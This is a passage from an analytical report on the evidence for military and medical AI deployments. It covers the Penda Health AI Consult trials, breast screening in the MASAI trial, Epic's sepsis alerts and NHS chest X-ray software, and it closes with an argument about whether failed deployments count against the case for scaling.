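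Independent testers are best placed to check such claims, but they review only some projects. The Pentagon's operational test office decides whether new weapons work as intended. In February 2026, its oversight list included just 15 of about 110 projects on one fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Most of those projects are not primarily about AI, but fast-track AI systems depend on the same office. GAO's auditors face another obstacle when they request highly sensitive material. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that the department and GAO agree on procedures for handling such requests.

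The Pentagon rarely gives a new system to every unit at once, so it could choose at random which units get it first and compare their errors with those of units still waiting. This comparison would separate the effect of the software from changes in rules, staff or enemy behaviour, which is not possible with the records from Somalia and Ukraine. The Pentagon could keep the details classified and let an independent office publish the overall result.

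It would also need reliable records of what happened after each decision, and the Pentagon has been losing some of these. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm, according to an unreleased report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The centre has also been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, but without reliable records of past cases, staff would have little to check the assistant's answers against.

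## Randomised trials of AI in patient care

Medical researchers have tested AI in randomised trials, which are missing from the military record. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients or clinicians get a new tool and which carry on as before. Before-and-after studies are weaker evidence. *Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of AI in ordinary outpatient care, in which before-and-after data showed treatment success for urinary infections rising from 75% to 80%. The software may have caused the rise, but so may a new guideline or a run of easier cases. Random assignment tends to balance such differences between the two groups, though some can remain by chance.

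Even a good trial may show fewer errors but no detectable improvement in health, because many patients recover despite an error. Suppose that 2% of patients fail to recover, that treatment errors cause a third of these failures, and that an AI tool prevents 13% of the errors. The failure rate then falls from 2% to about 1.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need around 400,000 patients in each group.

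### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice but often has no specialist to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult to check these clinicians' work.

Whenever a clinician finishes one part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes and a summary of clinical guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow is a warning that the clinician may open. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge but can overrule. Penda preferred a fast model to a slower reasoning model, because a warning is hard to act on once the clinician has explained the treatment to the patient.

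Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the introduction of AI Consult in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

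In the first month, treatment errors had fallen by only about 4%, which could have been chance. The software had become slow, and clinicians who saw the red warnings left nearly as many unresolved as those who didn't see them. Penda made the software faster, coached the clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning then fell from 35–40% to 20%, though Penda had not moved to a more capable model.

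The effect on patients was much less clear. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet eight days later, only 4.3% of patients in the comparison group and 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 38% of patients answered. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of treatment, since those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so.

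The evidence that errors fell also has weaknesses. The raters judged written notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. Doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but they didn't know who had the tool, so their disagreement should mostly hide a real difference rather than create a false one. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

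### No clear benefit to Penda's patients

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was designed to measure patients' health and began four days after the first ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

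The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had used AI.

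Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The estimated odds of failure were therefore 23% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The AI group had slightly more failures but a lower adjusted risk, probably because its patients came from a different mix of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the comparison group. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and the tool cuts both rates by a quarter. If 70% of the AI group but 40% of the comparison group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rates will be 2.3% with the tool and 2.2% without it. At Penda, the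 estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, though each was very uncertain.

Agweyu and colleagues offer several explanations for the result. They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it was unlikely to detect a modest improvement. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Recovery also depends on more than the consultation. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement. Clinicians in the same building may have shared what they learned from the tool, and nobody gave them incentives to follow its advice.

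Timing may also have made AI Consult look less useful than it was. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. If some of them then joined the trial's comparison group, they would have brought those habits with them, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

The tool did improve the notes in the trial. In the 2,000 consultations the panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high with AI. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 20% of these warnings fully and 57% partly. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

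The result therefore makes a very large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. A small benefit could still be worthwhile, since the model cost about 4 cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The 14-day follow-up could also easily miss the benefit of catching a condition that would cause harm later. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would have sent home. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

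### Tools that clinicians stopped using

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, which combines several language models, in an emergency department. The study was an early-stage comparison of two units working in parallel, so it is weaker evidence than the Penda trial. It followed 1,138 patients over four weeks, according to Yesil (2026) in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, which is only about 3% of the stay and may have been due to chance.

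The share of doctors using SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% during the study. Each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance four hours later. Doctors used it most when they needed a radiology consultation, so they may have saved it for the cases where they expected the most help.

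Chin and colleagues found a similar decline at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in a randomised trial of software that summarises patients' records. UCLA ran the trial before introducing the tool throughout its health system, according to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*. The trial included 284 clinicians and lasted 90 days in early 2026. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that clinicians with the tool interacted with 21.5% of its summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third. More than half of the users were concerned about inaccurate information or other limitations.

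The software saved these clinicians only 1.2 seconds each time they worked on a record, but they reported less burnout, and their mental workload score fell by 27 points on a 400-point scale. A summary may be reassuring even if it saves no time. However, the clinicians knew whether they had the tool, and people who have just been given something meant to help them may answer more positively. That bias is less likely to affect the measured time than the survey answers.

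Other trials have also found gains in speed or detection without better results. Certified diagnostic software more than halved the time doctors spent on difficult rheumatology cases but did not make their diagnoses more accurate, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The review of outpatient care mentioned above included two trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither found a benefit. In a trial on muscle and joint problems, patients' physical function was better with usual care.

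### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest success is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, aided by the software's findings. Transpara is a convolutional neural network, a type of network that suits images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

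The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was clearer in the full trial, where radiologists found cancer in 338 women with AI and 262 without it, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*. Those are rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, an increase of 29% with AI.

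AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.12, so roughly one scan in eight still went to two radiologists. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so radiologists did not find the extra cancers simply by calling back many more healthy women.

Finding more cancers does not by itself show that patients benefit, because some of those cancers might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

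MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than the old method by more than 20%, the margin the researchers had set. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so AI-supported screening passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening finds, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. For the AI group, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Most of the improvement came from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists found at screening, as interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Apart from chance, the other 1.2 must be cancers that would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused symptoms.

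*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, treats the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but the next round of screening would be a better test. If radiologists then found fewer cancers in the AI group, that would show the software had brought diagnoses forward, but not directly that fewer women died. The saving in radiologists' time is already well established, though it may not carry over to every programme. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that such gains depend on the software and on how a programme uses it.

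### Taking notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to use one of two scribes or work as usual for two months. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those working as usual (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors using Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that was not statistically significant.

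The doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, Nabla cut the time spent on their notes by about a third. Surveys also suggested less exhaustion and a lower workload with either scribe, although the answers have the same weakness as those in the chart-summary trial. Doctors said they "occasionally" saw inaccuracies that mattered clinically, so they still had to check the drafts.

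Afshar and colleagues tested an ambient AI scribe in a stepped-wedge trial, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, but in a random order. The scribe saved about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) of documentation a day without making the notes worse, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, adds that exhaustion fell significantly but professional fulfilment did not significantly improve.

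*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 13 studies of scribes, found only these two randomised trials and judged the certainty of the evidence to be limited. Neither trial was mainly about patients' health, which is reasonable because scribes are meant to save clinicians effort. But the results can't show that scribes make patients healthier.

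### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the main studies. Where it gives two figures, the one with AI comes first.

| Task | Model | Process result | Outcome result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking care at Penda, 2025 study | GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024 | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Not feeling better: 3.8% and 4.3%, not significant |
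| Checking care at Penda, 2026 trial | GPT-4o, version of May 2025 | More appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans | Treatment failure: odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Advice in an emergency department | SHAKED, several language models, published 2026 | 99 of 100 outputs appropriate, but use fell to 30% | Stay of 4.9 hours in both units |
| Summarising records | Epic's generative tool, early 2026 | 1.2 seconds saved per use | Clinicians reported less burnout |
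| Sorting mammograms | Transpara, a specialised image network, used from 2021 | 29% more cancers found, 44% fewer readings | Interval cancers: ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18), not inferior |
| Drafting notes, Lukac | Nabla and DAX Copilot, late 2024 | 9.5% less writing time with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | Clinicians reported less exhaustion |
| Drafting notes, Afshar | A generative scribe, published by early 2026 | 22 minutes less documentation a day | Clinicians reported less exhaustion |

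MASAI and the 2026 Penda trial had similar results on the outcome closest to patients' health. Both estimates favoured AI, but both intervals included no effect. Each trial recorded fewer than 200 of the relevant events, and the interval cancers counted in MASAI are even rarer than the treatment failures counted in the Penda trial. MASAI counts as a success largely because its researchers only had to show that screening did not get much worse while radiologists did far less work. AI Consult added a check to a normal consultation and saved no time, so the case for it depended on better health. Agweyu and colleagues had not set a non-inferiority margin in advance, so they could not claim non-inferiority.

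The successful tools also took over some of the work. Transpara sorted every scan automatically, and a scribe produced a draft the doctor would otherwise have had to write. SHAKED, the record summaries and AI Consult gave clinicians more to read. Such advice helps only if a busy person looks at it, trusts it and changes a decision, and some of the benefit can be lost at each step.

How much AI helps also depends on the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software flags something in an image, rather than in open-ended reasoning about a patient. As in military intelligence, AI has done better where answers are easy to check. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious area on a mammogram is cancer, but a patient with a fever may recover without learning the cause.

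These trials do not show how much a more capable model would help, because the tasks changed along with the models. Penda designed AI Consult to work with any language model, so it could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to GPT-4o or a newer model and comparing errors and treatment failures. The panel already considered most of GPT-4o's red warnings appropriate, so a newer model would have to help mainly by flagging problems that GPT-4o missed or by giving advice that clinicians were more willing to follow.

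## Medical AI observed after its introduction

Most medical AI reaches hospitals without a randomised trial like MASAI or the one at Penda. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked up every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Only three of these had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life.

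### What the device count can miss

The study combined the FDA's list of devices with a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. One program searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Another collected trial numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Reviewers then read the trials' entries on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or a similar technical measure as their main outcome, and three had a process measure such as speed. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and only nine trials enrolled more than 500 people.

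This method probably misses some trials. A summary written at the time of clearance can't mention a trial that began later. The search covered only one registry, so it would not find a trial such as LungIMPACT, described below, whose organisers registered it elsewhere. Trials that measured patients' health as a secondary outcome didn't count towards the three. The method also overcounts slightly, because four of the 34 "prospective" trials looked back at existing data.

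Even so, the true number would have to be 45 times the count for a tenth of the devices to have been tested on patients' health. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* supports this with an independent count of six randomised trials reported for 691 devices cleared by 2023.

The main reason is that most devices reach the market after the company shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which may itself never have been tested for its effect on patients' health. Trials are expensive, insurers often pay without them, and the software may be out of date by the time a trial ends. Some devices hardly need a trial. For example, software that measures an organ on a scan can be checked against a careful human measurement. Abulibdeh and colleagues also didn't compare the AI devices with devices without AI, which may have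 been tested just as rarely. Their count therefore shows that little is known about the benefits, not that there are none.

### Watson for Oncology and Google's eye screening

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. IBM developed it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, the developers had trained the system largely on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records.

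Researchers usually judged Watson by how often it agreed with local doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite agreement of 33% in Denmark and 12% for stomach cancer in China. The Chinese study, by Zhou and colleagues (2019), also found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer. Watson had learned one hospital's treatment practices, which didn't always suit other countries. Chinese doctors, for example, often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a drug not approved in the United States, and this is likely one reason agreement was lower for that cancer.

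Agreement with doctors is a poor test of a medical AI system. A system that always agreed with them would score 100% without changing any of their decisions, while one that disagreed might be right. Only the patients' later health could show who was right, and the agreement studies didn't track it. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022.

Google's model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, had matched specialists on stored photographs but ran into trouble in Thailand. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks, while the model could answer in minutes. Beede and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, observed 11 clinics as they began using it.

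The developers designed the model to reject any photograph that was too poor to grade safely. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, and slow internet connections held up the queue. If the two photographs of each patient had failed independently, 38% of patients would have had at least one rejected. The real share was probably lower, since a bright room tends to spoil both. The rules required patients with a rejected photograph to see a specialist at another hospital, even when a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, to spare them the journey.

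This was distribution shift, but the system's cautious design meant that it caused extra work rather than wrong diagnoses. Later results were better. In a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the model detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who read the same images. This is good evidence that the model can work in ordinary clinics. But every patient was screened with AI, so the study couldn't show whether AI screening reduced sight loss.

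### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within hours or days. In 2018 Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, counting an alert whenever the score reached 6. The table is based on the paper's published figures.

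| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays, about eight for each sepsis case it caught. This ratio assumes one alert per stay. Staff would have had more alerts to read if they saw a new one each time the score rose.

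The chance that a patient had sepsis was 6.6% overall, 12.1% after an alert and still 5.4% without one. Flagging the same number of hospital stays at random would have caught about 460 cases, fewer than the model caught. But a nurse could not safely monitor a patient less closely just because no alert had appeared.

Most of the 843 detected cases were also flagged too late to matter, or when doctors already suspected the illness. Only 183 involved patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, so there were 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

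Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about when the illness begins. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because of their suspicion and then appear to have predicted the diagnosis. Results also varied between hospitals. The usual summary measure is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.63 at Michigan, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests.

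Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of risk factors, with a combination of many small decision trees that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The ranking measure rose to between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, the new version would have flagged four to eight visits for each true case, compared with seven to 14 for the first version.

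These figures slightly overstate the new model's performance. It gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before a reliable score was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. If an alert counts as correct only when the patient develops sepsis within the next 12 hours, there are still 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. In August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the first version.

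Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. They also point out a problem that affects any test of a warning system already in use. Under their definition, a patient has sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders is more likely to be counted as correct. An alert that leads to early treatment may also prevent the organ damage and then be counted as a false alarm. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests that the first effect was small.

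A poor predictor can still be useful if staff have a good way of acting on its alerts. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a small randomised test of Epic's first model in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland. When doctors and pharmacists could see the alerts, flagged patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0.

### Chest scans in the NHS

In 2023 NHS England, which runs the public health service, set aside £21 million for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans in 66 hospital trusts. It aimed to find lung cancer sooner and shorten queues. Contracts were due by November 2023 and first use in December, but the first sites started in May 2024, according to *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025). The tools were running in 24 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June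 2025.

Few of the causes of delay had to do with how well the software reads a scan. Radiologists were too busy to help choose a product, and some members of the selection panels weren't confident they could tell the bids apart. Losing suppliers challenged the decisions, sometimes through lawyers. Regional networks picked the software but could not sign contracts for their trusts, and each trust had its own computer systems and approval process. A better model would have removed almost none of these obstacles. The delays also held up the evaluation. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, could not study how staff used the tools because too few were in use.

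Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) describes the second phase of the evaluation, which examined AI tools for chest diagnostics in use. Staff liked the tools and found them reassuring. Where the team could measure it, the software moved about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer to the front of the queue. Costs were lower than before, but the gain in patients' health was negligible. Some trusts followed up more patients after the software arrived and others fewer, and the researchers couldn't tell why. Many trusts lacked the data to monitor the effect. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

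The comparison was with the period just before each trust introduced the software, so something else could explain any change. A trust may introduce AI when its backlog is at its worst, and backlogs often shrink after that anyway. It may also hire staff at the same time. At a Scottish hospital, the average time to lung cancer treatment fell from 58 to 51 days after it introduced AI for chest X-rays. But the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a person to guide patients through the system, any of which could have caused the fall.

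*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English NHS trusts. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, while on other days it marked the images but didn't change their order. Both kinds of day had the same staff and scanners, so the order of the queue was the only systematic difference.

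| Median time from X-ray | Queue reordered | Normal queue |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get their CT scans or diagnoses measurably sooner. The two-day difference in diagnosis could easily be due to chance, and the cancers were no less advanced. Thirteen hours is only about 1% of the 46-day wait, most of which came after the report, when patients needed scanners and appointments that the hospitals didn't have. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used no AI. A radiographer read each X-ray immediately and sent suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 to 32 days.

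LungIMPACT tested only the reordering of the queue. Radiologists saw the software's marks whether or not the queue was reordered that day, so the marks may have helped them in ways the trial could not detect. In 53 of the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, the software had flagged something on an X-ray that a human had reported as normal. Their diagnosis took a median of 106 days, compared with 38 when both had found something abnormal. Following up every flag might have found some of those cancers earlier, but it would also have led to many unnecessary follow-ups. Experts who reviewed the X-rays on which the software and the human report disagreed found nothing that needed action in about three-quarters of them.

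The British government announced in June 2026 that it would spend £20 million to bring the technology to every trust in England by 2029. The government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology proven and reports that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". The figure comes from 25 trusts, according to LBC, a British broadcaster.

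The wording leaves it unclear whether the four days also refer to complex cases. If they refer to all cases, the comparison means little. For example, if one X-ray in five were complex and took eight days, and the rest took three, the average would already be four days without AI. In LungIMPACT, the median report took about two days even with the normal queue. The government may still be right that the software speeds up reports, since the trial found that too. But the trial contradicts the inference that faster reports lead to faster diagnosis, at least for patients whose family doctors requested the X-ray.

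### Whether doctors lose skill

An AI tool that helps doctors while they use it could still do harm if they get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can draw a box around possible polyps, which are growths that may turn into cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that, in many randomised trials, doctors detected more adenomas, the main precancerous kind, with this help. The review adds that nobody yet knows whether this reduces deaths from bowel cancer, because many of the extra growths are tiny.

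In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it was probably not due to chance.

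The fall in detection could still have a cause other than lost skill. After the centres introduced AI, doctors may have examined different patients without it, perhaps those in whom they expected to find less. Adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics didn't remove the difference, but it couldn't account for characteristics that nobody recorded. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would have shown whether detection was falling there too.

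*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share changed little, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The share for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it.

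The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but they did not keep the improvement without it. When the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp without the software were practically the same as before AI (ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The group's unadjusted share of 36.3% suggests some learning, but three of the seven doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and those who did the most had high rates to begin with.

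The odds ratio for the experienced doctors was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's adjusted estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, but its own interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with it. Both results are compatible with a modest loss of skill, to a detection rate of about 23%. The Norwegian study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so other changes over its three and a half years could have hidden a loss of skill or been mistaken for one.

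Together, the two studies suggest that the software's benefits and harms depend on a doctor's experience. Beginners gained while they had the software and showed no clear loss afterwards. Experienced doctors had no measurable gain in the Norwegian study, and the Polish study found a loss among them. For experienced doctors, even a small decline would matter whenever the software was unavailable, since the Norwegian figures show no benefit to offset it.

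## Whether failed deployments count against scaling

Most of the military and medical projects described so far delivered less than their supporters promised. A critic of scaling might argue from this record as follows:

1. Developers say that enough data and computing power will produce powerful general AI.
2. They also say that powerful AI will give armies an advantage and make patients healthier.
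3. Armies and hospitals have used AI, and these benefits did not appear.
4. So scale is not enough to produce general AI.

Failed military and medical deployments don't by themselves show that scale is not enough. Suppose that enough scale always produces powerful AI, and that powerful AI always brings the promised benefits. If the benefits are missing, it follows only that the systems in use lacked the necessary scale, which is consistent with the case for larger data centres. To conclude that scale is not enough, a critic also has to show that armies and hospitals were using AI at the scale said to be sufficient, and that nothing else prevented a powerful system from bringing the benefits.

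Failed deployments are doubtful evidence against scaling. Maven helped the United States strike ten times as many targets in a day, but Iran kept fighting. Software sped up X-ray reports in English hospitals, but patients still had to wait for scanners. A far more capable model would have been used against the same enemy and in hospitals with the same shortage of scanners.

The third step is only partly true. Swedish radiologists using AI found more breast cancers with fewer readings, and the US Air Force's planning software beat human planners in an experiment. But there is little evidence of the final benefit, such as a war won or patients in better health. In medicine, that is partly because most trials were too small to detect a modest improvement.

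### What went wrong in each case

The table gives the most likely cause of each main disappointment: an error by the model, outdated or otherwise inadequate data, the way people used the system, or a poorly chosen goal. These attributions are judgements, because few investigations tried to separate the causes.

| Case | Type of system | Large general model? | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
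| Maven in the Iran war | Image recognition and ranking software, with Claude added later | In part | Goal: striking more targets did not decide the war |
| School in Minab | Target database and Maven | Unclear | Stale, unconnected data, which nobody checked |
| Maven in Somalia | Early image recognition | No | Human use: looser rules for strikes |
| Lavender in Gaza | Program that scored people from surveillance data | None reported | Model error and hurried human checks |
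| Replicator | Drones and boats | No | None of the four: mainly cost, hardware and production |
| Penda trial, 2026 | GPT-4o | Yes | Human use: clinicians followed few warnings fully |
| SHAKED in an emergency department | Several language models | Yes | Human use: doctors stopped opening it |
| Record summaries at UCLA | Generative language tool | Probably | Human use: clinicians ignored most summaries |
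| Watson for Oncology | Specialised advice system | No | Model error, after training on invented cases |
| Eye screening in Thailand | Specialised image network | No | Data: photographs too poor to grade |
| Epic's first sepsis alert | Logistic regression | No | Model error |
| Chest X-rays in LungIMPACT | Specialised image software | No | Goal: it sped up a step that caused little of the delay |
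| Colonoscopy in Poland | Specialised image software | No | Human use: possible loss of skill |

Only three of the 13 cases clearly or probably depended on a large general model. Eight did not involve one, as far as anyone has reported. When a weighted sum of risk factors fails to detect sepsis, we learn almost nothing about what a model with a trillion parameters could do. Epic later improved its alert by using a different method and each hospital's own data, which has little to do with scaling language models. We learn even less about scaling from the cases with a poorly chosen goal, since a larger model would have been given the same goal.

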